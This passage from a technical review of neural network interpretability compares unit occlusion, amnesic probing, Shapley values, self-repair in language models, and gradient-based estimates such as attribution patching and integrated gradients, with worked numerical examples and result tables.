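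Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that the index can miss useful units, because a unit that carries a little information about every class gets a low value. They therefore repeated the experiments with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reveals about the class in general, and got similar results.

Morcos and colleagues also occluded growing sets of units in random order. Networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 images with true labels, the five that did best on new images withstood occlusion better than the five that did worst. Networks that generalise well therefore seem to rely less on any single unit. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying them could be a misleading way to understand a network.

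### Small overall losses and large losses for one class

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the occlusions but measured the loss of accuracy for each class separately. They tested AlexNet and ResNet18, each trained once on ImageNet and once on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

One AlexNet unit responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points, although no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

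These results are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues because overall accuracy is an average over classes. Suppose removing one unit lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points on one class and doesn't change it on the other 364. Overall accuracy then falls by 50/365, or about 0.14 points. If removing another unit lowers accuracy by 0.5 points on every class, overall accuracy falls by 0.5 points, so that unit looks more than three times as important. Ranking units by their effect on overall accuracy therefore tends to place unselective units above selective ones.

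Zhou and colleagues found that removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less, but reduced accuracy on the most affected class more. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found that some units mattered for most classes, others only for particular classes, and some not at all.

Each class's loss is measured on only 200 test images, so the largest of the 365 losses will be above zero by chance. Zhou and colleagues' comparison with random directions helps rule out chance as the whole explanation. They rotated the layer's activations at random, removed one rotated coordinate at a time and rotated back. Removing these directions caused smaller maximum losses than removing real units. The researchers could also predict, from what a unit responded to, which class its removal would hurt most. A simple classifier fitted on three networks was right for about 39%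 of the units in two others, compared with about 0.3% for guessing among 365 classes.

Occlusion tests a network after training, when later layers have already adapted to the units in earlier ones, so it does not show that a network has to have selective units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an experiment by Leavitt and Morcos that penalised selectivity during training. The networks learned without it, and in some cases selectivity impaired them. The timing may matter, though, because *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) finds that selectivity is important for learning in the first few epochs (passes through the training data).

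### Removing the units that matter most to one class

If a class depends on a few units, removing those units together should destroy the network's ability to recognise that class while leaving its ability to recognise other classes mostly intact. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, tested this on a VGG16 network trained to recognise 365 classes of scene. They set each of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer to zero in turn and, for each class, ranked the channels by how much accuracy the class lost. They ranked the channels on training images but measured the effect of removing the top-ranked ones together on other images, so that luck in the ranking would not inflate the result.

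The test measured how accurately the network told each class from all the others, with the two groups weighted so that guessing gives 50%. The four most important channels for "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Channels removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
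| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The right-hand column gives accuracy at choosing among all 365 classes, where guessing would get 0.27%. That accuracy barely changed when Bau and colleagues removed the 20 channels, so the loss for ski resorts didn't come from general damage to the network. The last row tests whether the 20 channels are enough without the others, and for ski resorts they nearly are.

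The same held across the 365 classes. On average, removing a class's top 20 channels left accuracy at 53.0%, while removing the other 492 instead lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points.

This is strong evidence that each class relies on a small group of channels in that layer. But Bau and colleagues ranked the channels by their individual effects, so two channels that can fully replace each other would both rank near the bottom, because removing either one alone has no effect. The joint test succeeded because enough of the important channels lowered performance somewhat when removed alone.

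Zhou and colleagues used a ranking that partly avoids this problem. They removed units one at a time, each time choosing the one whose loss did the most further damage. Removing five units chosen this way lowered accuracy on a class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units had almost no effect. This procedure can find the second of two interchangeable units once the first is gone, but neither ranks high while both are present.

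### Amnesic probing

Language researchers ask a similar question about properties such as part of speech, which a network may spread over hundreds of units. They usually train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from a layer's activations. A successful probe shows that the layer contains the information, but the network may not use it.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore removed the property and checked whether the network's predictions changed. Their procedure, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear probe to predict the property and removes from the activations every direction the probe uses. It repeats this on what remains until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label.

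Removing many directions might do damage regardless of what they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. If that did as much harm, they did not count the result as evidence that the network used the property. As a second control, they gave the correct value of the property back to the network and retrained the output layer. If accuracy didn't recover, the procedure had removed more than the property.

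They tested BERT, a language model that learns by predicting hidden words from their context. The table shows its accuracy at predicting words from the last layer's activations. In this version the input included the word to predict, so the starting accuracy is about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
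| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe detected the start of a phrase with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing, yet removing this information did not hurt the network's performance. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt performance.

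When the words were hidden, as in BERT's training, removing information about the broad part of speech lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 54.6%. The drop varied widely between parts of speech, as it did between scenes in Zhou and colleagues' work. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns.

The controls matter most for grammatical relations between words, such as subject and object. With the words hidden, removing either this property or random directions left accuracy at 4.67%, because the procedure removed so many directions that almost nothing was left. By Elazar and colleagues' rule, this result is no evidence that BERT uses the property.

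*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) confirms that the procedure can remove too much. In two of its three tests, removing random directions hurt the model more than removing the property did. Two newer removal methods, mean projection and LEACE, did not have this problem. Mean projection removes only the directions that separate the average activations of the labels, and LEACE makes the smallest change that prevents any linear probe from detecting the property.

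All these methods remove only information that a linear probe can detect. When Elazar and colleagues removed the broad part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. Later layers can evidently rebuild the property from information the removal left behind. A small effect on the output might therefore mean either that the network doesn't need the property or that later layers rebuilt it.

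### Redundant units

Occluding a unit, however precisely, can have no effect when another unit carries the same information. In the example network, removing $h_A$ or $h_B$ alone has no effect, while removing both has an effect of 2, so the individual effects don't add up to the joint effect.

Real networks behave like this too. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) warns that redundancy can make single-unit occlusion misleading. It describes earlier work in which selectivity seemed not to help when units were removed one at a time, but seemed to help when many were removed together. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that GPT-2-small could still complete the sentences about Mary and John after they removed any single MLP block except the first, but not after they removed all the MLP blocks following the first.

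Training can encourage such redundancy. Dropout sets a random fraction of units to zero at each training step, and Morcos and colleagues reasoned that a network could withstand the loss of that fraction by copying information into just enough units. They tested this on MNIST with dropout fractions of 10%, 20% and 30%. Accuracy held until they had removed about the same fraction of units as dropout had zeroed in training. Beyond that, networks trained on shuffled labels deteriorated much faster than networks trained on true labels.

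One way to give credit to redundant units is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ units, and let $v(S)$ be the score when the units in $S$ keep their activations and the rest are zero. The Shapley value of unit $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

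In other words, we start with every unit at zero, restore them one at a time in random order, and average how much the score rises when unit $i$ returns. The fraction in the formula is the probability that exactly the units in $S$ come before $i$.

In the example, whichever of $h_A$ and $h_B$ is restored first raises the score by 2, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1. $h_C$ always adds 1, so its value is also 1. The three values add up to the full score of 3 because the score is 0 when all three units are zero.

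The exact calculation requires the score for every subset of units. Three units have 8 subsets, 20 have about a million, and the 512 channels in Bau and colleagues' layer have about $10^{154}$. Sampling random orders takes less computation, but 1,000 orders for that layer would still require 512,000 runs of the upper part of the network for each image. For $h_A$, which contributes 2 in half the orders and 0 in the rest, 1,000 orders would give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.03.

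A Shapley value also discards information about how the units work together. Here are three ways in which two units could jointly contribute 2 to a score:

| How the units combine | Loss without the first | Loss without the second | Loss without both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Each adds 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Both are necessary | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

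The Shapley values are the same in every row, but the occlusion results differ. Shapley values also shrink as the number of copies grows. If any one of 100 interchangeable units could supply the 2 points, each would have a value of 0.02, and someone who examined the units one by one might conclude that the whole group was unimportant.

### Self-repair in language models

In the example, $h_B$ has the same activation whether or not $h_A$ is present. But some components of language models change their behaviour when an earlier component is missing, and partly compensate for it. Researchers call this self-repair.

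Wang and colleagues found an early case while working out by hand the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2-small. A few attention heads, which they called name movers, copy the correct name to the output. When they replaced these heads' outputs with averages from sentences about unrelated names, other heads began to copy the correct name. These backup heads don't normally do this on the task, so occluding each head separately in the intact model would have given little reason to notice them.

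McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements, such as which sport a named athlete plays. They compared each layer's direct contribution to the output score with the change in the score after occluding that layer. For most prompts and layers, the change was smaller than the direct contribution. They had expected it to be larger, since occlusion removes the direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

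To find out why, they occluded one attention layer and recorded the direct contributions of all the layers after it. In their illustrative cases, one later attention layer contributed much more than before, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. The later MLP blocks, which had been lowering the score, lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, so the effect can't be explained by training with missing units.

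Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for individual heads on ordinary text. They define it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct contribution}$$

where the first term is the change in the score for the correct next word, and the second is the change in the occluded head's own contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and occluding it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

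In one study, researchers replaced the outputs of attention heads with outputs from unrelated text, in several families of models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, meaning that components after the head compensated for the change. This compensation was usually incomplete and varied a great deal from word to word. Sometimes it was too strong, and the score for the correct word rose.

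Part of the effect comes from normalization. Before computing the output, these models divide the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Occluding a head tends to make the stream shorter, so the new divisor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. If nothing else reacts, the change in the score is

$$\Delta\text{score} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct contribution}$$

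Suppose the score is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and $S/S' = 1.02$. The score then changes by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$, so a 2% change in the divisor offsets more than a third of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they treat this figure as rough because the measurements are so noisy.

Another part comes from an effect called anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to the score, and a later MLP block subtracts 0.7 in response. Occluding the head removes both effects, so the score falls by only 0.3. A few units in the MLP block often produce much of this subtraction, and they differ from one prompt to another.

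The cap in the example network works in the same way. The direct contribution of $h_A$ to the score is 3, and the cap subtracts 3.5 from the total. When $h_A$ is zero, the cap subtracts only 0.5, so the score does not change. By Rushing and Nanda's formula, self-repair is $0 - (-3) = 3$, even though nothing in the network has taken over the role of $h_A$. In cases like this, the direct contribution is a poor measure of the unit's importance because it ignores what later components subtract.

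The backup heads are harder to explain this way. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can do the same job and that the first to act also signals that the job is done. If that head is missing, there is no signal, and a later head does the job. In support of this, they found that some heads contributed less when their own output was added to their input. But some common kinds of head don't seem to have backups, so this is at most a partial explanation.

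Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, describes two other recent papers on this problem. Gong and colleagues found across nine models that occlusion activates dormant backups, which distort importance scores. Guo and colleagues used paired interventions to separate components that carry relevant information from components whose removal makes the model worse.

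### When patching flips a decision and removal doesn't

Khemais also gives a theorem showing that patching in one component's activation can be enough to flip a decision, even when removing a single component never does.

In the model behind the theorem, each component $i$ adds an amount $\alpha_i(x)$, weighted by a fixed number $\beta_i$, to a score whose sign determines the decision:

$$s(x) = s_0(x) + \sum_i \beta_i\,\alpha_i(x)$$

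Take an input $x_A$ with a positive score and an input $x_B$ with a negative one. Patching component $i$ from $x_A$ into $x_B$ changes the score by

$$\beta_i\big(\alpha_i(x_A) - \alpha_i(x_B)\big)$$

while removing the component from $x_B$ changes the score by

$$-\beta_i\,\alpha_i(x_B)$$

Patching therefore depends on how much the component differs between the two inputs, and removal depends on its value at $x_B$. Neither quantity limits the other. If a component has the same large value on both inputs, patching it does nothing, but removing it may change the score greatly.

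For the opposite case, let two components each have weight 1, with value 1 on $x_A$ and −0.5 on $x_B$, and let $s_0 = 0$. The scores are 2 and −1. Patching either component's value from $x_A$ into $x_B$ gives $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, which flips the decision, but removing either component from $x_B$ gives −0.5, which leaves the decision unchanged.

Khemais attributes this result to redundancy, but it can occur without redundancy. If we keep only one of the components and set $s_0$ to −0.5 on both inputs, the score on $x_B$ is still −1, patching still raises it to 0.5, and removal still raises it only to −0.5. The results differ because patching changes the component's value by 1.5 and removal changes it by 0.5. Removal changes the score in both versions, so the component looks dispensable only if we measure its importance by whether the decision flips.

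The example network shows the same disagreement, and its redundancy is real. Setting $x_1$ to zero while keeping $x_2$ at 0.1 gives a score of 1. Patching in $h_A = 3$ from the original input raises the score to 3, so $h_A$ alone can supply the whole effect of $x_1$. Yet removing $h_A$ when the network runs on the original input still does not change the score, because $h_B$ remains.

The theorem concerns edits to a model's weights, but Khemais proves that editing one component's output weights has the same effect as making the corresponding change to its activations. The more restrictive assumption is that removing a component leaves the others unchanged, which rules out self-repair. In experiments on small transformers trained on artificial tasks, the theory's predictions were less accurate when components interacted more strongly (rank correlation −0.83 over 39 settings).

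Since the theorem involves no repair, a large patching effect combined with a small removal effect does not prove that a model repairs itself. Showing repair requires measuring the later components before and after the occlusion, as McGrath and colleagues did.

### Whether a zero effect is an error

Rushing and Nanda ask what the "true effect" of a component is when later components fully make up for its loss. The component could be irrelevant, or it could be important but have a substitute. For $h_A$, occlusion gives an effect of 0, the direct contribution is 3 and the Shapley value is 1. All three calculations are correct, so the choice between them depends on which question one wants to answer.

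Occlusion measures the effect of removing only one unit while the rest of the network can respond as usual. For $h_A$ that effect is zero. Someone who wants to make the network smaller by deleting one unit needs this measurement. If they relied on the direct contribution of 3 instead, they would be wrongly reluctant to delete $h_A$.

A zero occlusion score doesn't show that the network ignores the information in a unit. $h_A$ scores zero, but it carries $x_1$, which the network relies on for 2 of its 3 points. Zero scores for several units also don't show that all of them can be deleted together. The network loses nothing if either $h_A$ or $h_B$ is deleted alone, but it loses 2 points if both are.

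Self-repair through normalization is a less clear case. The rescaling is part of how the model works, so the small change in the score is real. But how much the stream shrinks depends on the replacement value. Rushing and Nanda found that replacing a helpful head's output with zero sometimes raised the score for the correct word, which is weak evidence that the model would do better without the head in normal use. They suggest using a replacement value other than zero or holding the divisor fixed during the occlusion.

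They also argue that self-repair is less of a problem for finding circuits than it might seem. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so a component may still stand out even when the network compensates for most of its loss. This doesn't help when the repair is complete, as with exact substitutes such as $h_A$ and $h_B$ or on some narrow tasks. In those cases, a researcher has to occlude suspected substitutes together, or occlude something they all depend on, such as $x_1$ in the example.

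## Derivatives in hidden layers as estimates of occlusion

Occluding the features of a hidden layer one at a time requires running the upper part of the network once per feature, and a language model can have billions. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion MLP units in the language model Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments), since each unit has a separate activation at every token. One backward pass gives the derivative of the score with respect to all of them, so researchers often use derivatives to estimate the effects of occlusion. Comparing the estimate with the true effect also shows how much the size of the change matters, since the derivative describes a tiny change to a feature and occlusion removes it.

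### The first-order estimate

Let $M(a)$ be the output score as a function of one feature's activation $a$, which may be a single number or a vector. Occlusion changes $a$ to $a + \delta$, and the true effect is $\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a)$. If the slope at $a$ stayed the same all the way to the replacement value, the effect would be

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta$$

The first-order estimate of the change in the score is $\delta$ times the derivative of the score with respect to the activation, where $\delta$ is the change in the activation. If the replacement value is zero, then $\delta = -a$, and the estimated fall in the score is the activation times this derivative. This is the hidden-layer version of derivative times input.

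The slope usually changes along the way. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the resulting error as

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \Phi(\delta), \qquad |\Phi(\delta)| \le \tfrac{1}{6} L \|\delta\|^3$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score at $a$, and $L$ is an upper bound on how fast those second derivatives change between $a$ and $a + \delta$. For small replacements the first term dominates. It grows with the square of the replacement's size, so halving $\delta$ cuts it to a quarter.

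*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives a case in which the estimate is twice the true effect. A network multiplies an input $X = 3$ by 4 and by 5, then multiplies the two results, which gives $12 \times 15 = 180$. Setting the input to zero lowers the output by 180. The output is $20X^2$, so its derivative at $X = 3$ is 120 and the first-order estimate is $3 \times 120 = 360$. The second derivative is 40, so the second-order term is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 40 \times 3^2 = 180$, and subtracting it from the first-order estimate gives the true effect.

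In the example network, setting three of the features to zero gives these results:

| Feature | Derivative | Estimated fall in score | True fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_C$ | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| $h_A$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $u$ | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The estimate is exact for $h_C$ because the score is linear in $h_C$. It is also right for $h_A$, since $h_B$ alone keeps $u$ above its cap. For $u$, the estimate is 0, so it misses the entire effect of occlusion. A second-order correction doesn't help because the second derivative at 5.5 is also 0, and the bound on $\Phi$ doesn't apply because the slope jumps at the cap.

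The estimate also depends on where we take the derivative. Suppose a researcher starts with $u$ at 0 and restores it to 5.5. The derivative at 0 is 1, so the estimated rise is 5.5, while the true rise is 2. Taking the derivative at 5.5 instead gives an estimate of 0.

### Following the whole path

Derivatives taken all along the way from $a$ to $a + \delta$ recover the effect exactly:

$$\Delta = \int_0^1 \nabla M(a + t\delta) \cdot \delta \; dt$$

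This is the fundamental theorem of calculus applied to a hidden layer. Ancona and colleagues used the same relation for a single input.

We can approximate the integral by dividing the path into $K$ equal steps, multiplying the derivative at the start of each step by the step's length, and adding the products. For $u$ going from 5.5 to 0 with $K = 5$, each step has length 1.1, and the steps start at 5.5, 4.4, 3.3, 2.2 and 1.1. The derivative is 1 at 1.1 and 0 at the other four points, so the estimated fall is $1 \times 1.1 = 1.1$.

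| Number of steps | Estimated fall in score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1.65 |
| 100 | 1.98 |
| Occlusion | 2 |

For a single feature this is a poor bargain, since 100 backward passes approximate what one forward run gives exactly. The saving comes from moving many features at once. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) do this in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced integrated gradients. The method moves every input together along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$, and gives feature $i$ the score

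$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\,dt$$

The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, and each step takes one backward pass regardless of the number of features. The baseline $x'$ serves the same purpose as the replacement value in occlusion, and choosing it raises the same difficulties.

Integrated gradients also works in a hidden layer, but there it no longer estimates the effect of removing one feature. In the example, $h_A$, $h_B$ and $h_C$ rise together from zero to their full values. The sum $u$ of $h_A$ and $h_B$ reaches the cap after $2/5.5$, or about 36%, of the path, and after that the derivatives for both units are zero. Integrated gradients therefore gives $h_A$, $h_B$ and $h_C$ scores of 1.09, 0.91 and 1, while occluding them one at a time gives 0, 0 and 1. The joint path divides the 2 points between the redundant units, much as the Shapley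 value does, whereas a separate path for each unit would give both of them zero. Zhang and Wang point out that the two versions of the method measure different things, though papers often use one name for both.

### Deciding which units to delete

The first-order estimate predates most methods in this subject. In *Skeletonization* (1988), Mozer and Smolensky wanted to trim small networks by deleting the units that mattered least. They defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it, which is a reliance score in this report's terms. Removing every unit in turn was slow, so they looked for a way to estimate relevance.

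They attached to each unit a number $\alpha_i$ that multiplies its activation. At $\alpha_i = 1$ the unit works as usual, and at $\alpha_i = 0$ it is gone. They then used the slope of the error $E$ at 1 to predict the error at 0:

$$E(\alpha_i = 0) - E(\alpha_i = 1) \approx -\frac{\partial E}{\partial \alpha_i} = -a_i\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial a_i}$$

The right-hand side is the first-order estimate for replacement with zero.

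Mozer and Smolensky found that squared error, the usual training objective at the time, makes every unit look nearly irrelevant when the network is doing well. If the target is 1 and the output is 0.98, the derivative of the squared error with respect to the output is only −0.04. They therefore computed relevance from the absolute error, whose derivative is −1 however close the output is to the target.

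Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) applied the estimate to image classifiers in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*. They multiplied each channel's activations by the derivatives of the training loss and averaged the products over the positions in each image. They then took the absolute value before averaging over images, so that positive and negative values from different images would not cancel.

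They checked the estimate by deleting each channel separately and computing the rank correlation between the true changes in loss and several criteria that take less computation. The first-order estimate generally matched the true ranking better than weight size or average activation did. Errors matter somewhat less in pruning because retraining can repair a wrong deletion. Someone trying to understand a network can't correct errors this way, and this criterion would delete a saturated feature like $u$ among the first.

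### Derivatives along a concept direction

The feature may also be a direction that stands for a human concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018) proposed this in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, under the name TCAV, for "testing with concept activation vectors". To ask whether a classifier's "zebra" score is sensitive to stripes, a researcher proceeds as follows:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and record one layer's activations on all of them.
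2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The vector $v$ at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept direction.
3. For each picture of a zebra, compute the derivative of the zebra score along that direction, $\nabla g(a) \cdot v$, where $g$ is the upper part of the network.
4. Report the fraction of zebra pictures for which this derivative is positive.

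Almost any two sets of pictures differ in some direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with many random sets. They keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from the scores of directions trained on random pictures alone.

The final score depends only on the signs of the derivatives. A derivative of 0.001 on every zebra gives the top score of 1, while a derivative of 5 on 40% of them and −0.1 on the rest gives 0.4. Turning the derivative into an estimate of occlusion would require multiplying it by the change in the amount of the direction, $r - v^\top a$, which TCAV doesn't do. Even then, the estimate would fail under saturation. In the example network, the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ across $h_A$ and $h_B$ has a derivative of 0, although removing it lowers the network's output by 2. For the same reason, stripes may get a low TCAV score when the classifier is already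 certain about well-striped zebras.

### Attribution patching

Neel Nanda's *Attribution Patching* (2023) brought the first-order estimate to language models, where the replacement usually comes from a contrasting prompt. Kramár and colleagues, who also credit Molchanov and colleagues with the idea, write it as

$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(n(x^{\text{noise}}) - n(x^{\text{clean}})\big)^\top \left.\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}\right|_{x^{\text{clean}}}$$

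where $n(x)$ is the activation of component $n$ on prompt $x$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the behaviour of interest. The procedure runs the model once on each prompt and then takes one backward pass from the clean run, which gives an estimate for every component at once. To score a component over many pairs of prompts, they average the absolute values, for the same reason as in pruning.

Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates as a filter. A researcher ranks the components by estimated effect, then checks them with real activation patching, starting from the top. This catches components whose effect the estimate exaggerates, but the researcher may never reach a component with a large effect and a tiny estimate. Kramár and colleagues therefore focus on missed components, and find two common causes.

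Saturated attention is one case where the derivative gives a poor estimate of occlusion. An attention head computes a score for each earlier position and passes the scores through the softmax function, which turns them into weights that add up to one. These weights set how much the head takes from each position. When only one position's score varies, its weight follows an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. Suppose a patch lowers that score, relative to the others, from 6 to −1. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.269, a drop of 0.729. The derivative at 6 is 0.0025, so the linear estimate is a drop of 0.017, about 42 times too small.

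To fix this, they recompute the softmax exactly, then multiply the true change in the attention weights by the derivative of $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to those weights. Doing this for all the affected components takes less computation than two extra runs of the model. In tests on Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter language model, this correction accounted for most of the improvement among attention components.

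The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers, which may have opposite signs. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1. A 10% error that changes the indirect effect to −0.99 lowers the estimated total to 0.01. Kramár and colleagues reduce the problem by repeating the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the derivative through that layer's contribution, and averaging the absolute values of the results. Blocking the indirect route in this example gives an estimate of 1, which keeps the average over layers well above 0.01.

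To check this explanation, they looked at the three worst misses that the method had corrected in MLP blocks. In two, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as heavy cancellation would produce. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation behind it must have been between indirect routes.

### When the estimate and single occlusion are both zero

Edin and colleagues describe a different problem with the softmax, which they call attention self-repair. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two positions with value 1 and ignores a position with value 0, so its output is 1. If we occlude the attention score of one of the attended positions, the softmax moves that position's weight to the other, and the output is still 1. The output changes only if we occlude both scores.

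The derivative behaves in the same way. Let $s_j$ be the weight on position $j$, and $g_j$ the derivative of the output score with respect to that weight. The derivative with respect to the attention score $a_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

Raising one attention score lowers the weights on the other positions. When the positions carry similar information, $g_j$ and $g_k$ are nearly equal, so the gain and the loss mostly cancel.

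The derivative is correct here as an estimate of single occlusion. But Edin and colleagues want the effect of losing both scores, so they change the backward pass. They recompute the softmax at a higher temperature, which evens out the weights so that positions with different values have more influence. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 instead of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the derivative for either of the matching positions becomes $0.4 \times 0.2 \times 1 = 0.08$ instead of 0. They also hold the normalization divisor fixed and halve the derivative wherever the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. The halving corrects the result in their earlier example from 360 to 180.

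The higher temperature was chosen by experiment rather than derived, because it came closest to the effect of joint occlusion. Since the method aims at joint occlusion, it can do worse at predicting single occlusions. When Zhang and Wang compared it with plain attribution patching on that task, it was significantly worse in 12 of 13 settings for the components with the largest effects.

### Relevance patching

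Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) replace the derivative with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. Their method, relevance patching, multiplies these coefficients by the change in activation and, like attribution patching, needs two forward passes and one backward pass. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 Large, they report a correlation with activation patching of 0.956 for the outputs of MLP blocks, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching.

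The example network suggests why this may work and when it may not. With the biases left out of the denominator, propagation gives $u$ a relevance of 2 for an activation of 5.5, a coefficient of about 0.36. If $u$ is set to zero, the estimated fall is 5.5 times this coefficient, or 2, which is exactly right. The coefficient is the average slope between zero and the current value, so it suits a replacement at or near zero. If the contrasting prompt instead has $u = 2$, the true effect is 0, but the estimate is a fall of $3.5 \times 0.36 \approx 1.27$, while plain attribution patching correctly gives 0.

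### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang add the second-order term to the estimate:

$$\hat\Delta_2 = \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\delta$$

Writing out $H$ for a large model is impractical, but the correction needs only the product $H\delta$, which can be computed by differentiating the scalar $\nabla M(a) \cdot \delta$. For large replacements, they split the path into $K$ steps and apply the correction at the start of each, which reduces their bound on the remaining error by a factor of $K^2$.

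They tested the estimates on attention heads in 14 combinations of model and task. "Names" is indirect object identification. In "Years", the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In "Facts", it completes factual statements after a random word has replaced one of the words in the prompt. The error is the average distance between the estimated and true effects for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

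| Task | Model | Attribution patching | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Path integral, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | GPT-2 | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Names | Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Names | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Names | Gemma-2-2B | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Names | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | |
| Years | GPT-2 | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
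| Years | Pythia-410M | 35.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 | 24.6 |
| Years | Gemma-2-2B | 7.4 | 0.6 | | |
| Years | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | |
| Facts | Pythia-410M | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Facts | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 | 32.0 |
| Facts | Gemma-2-2B | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Facts | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | |
| Facts | Gemma-2-9B | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | |

The single-step correction helps everywhere except on names in Pythia-410M, where it more than doubles the error because the replacements are too large for one step. For example, on the S-shaped attention curve, lowering a relative attention score from 2 to −4 reduces the weight by 0.86. The first-order estimate of this reduction is 0.63, and the second-order estimate is 2.07, which is impossible for a weight between 0 and 1. Three second-order steps of 2 each give an estimate of 0.92.

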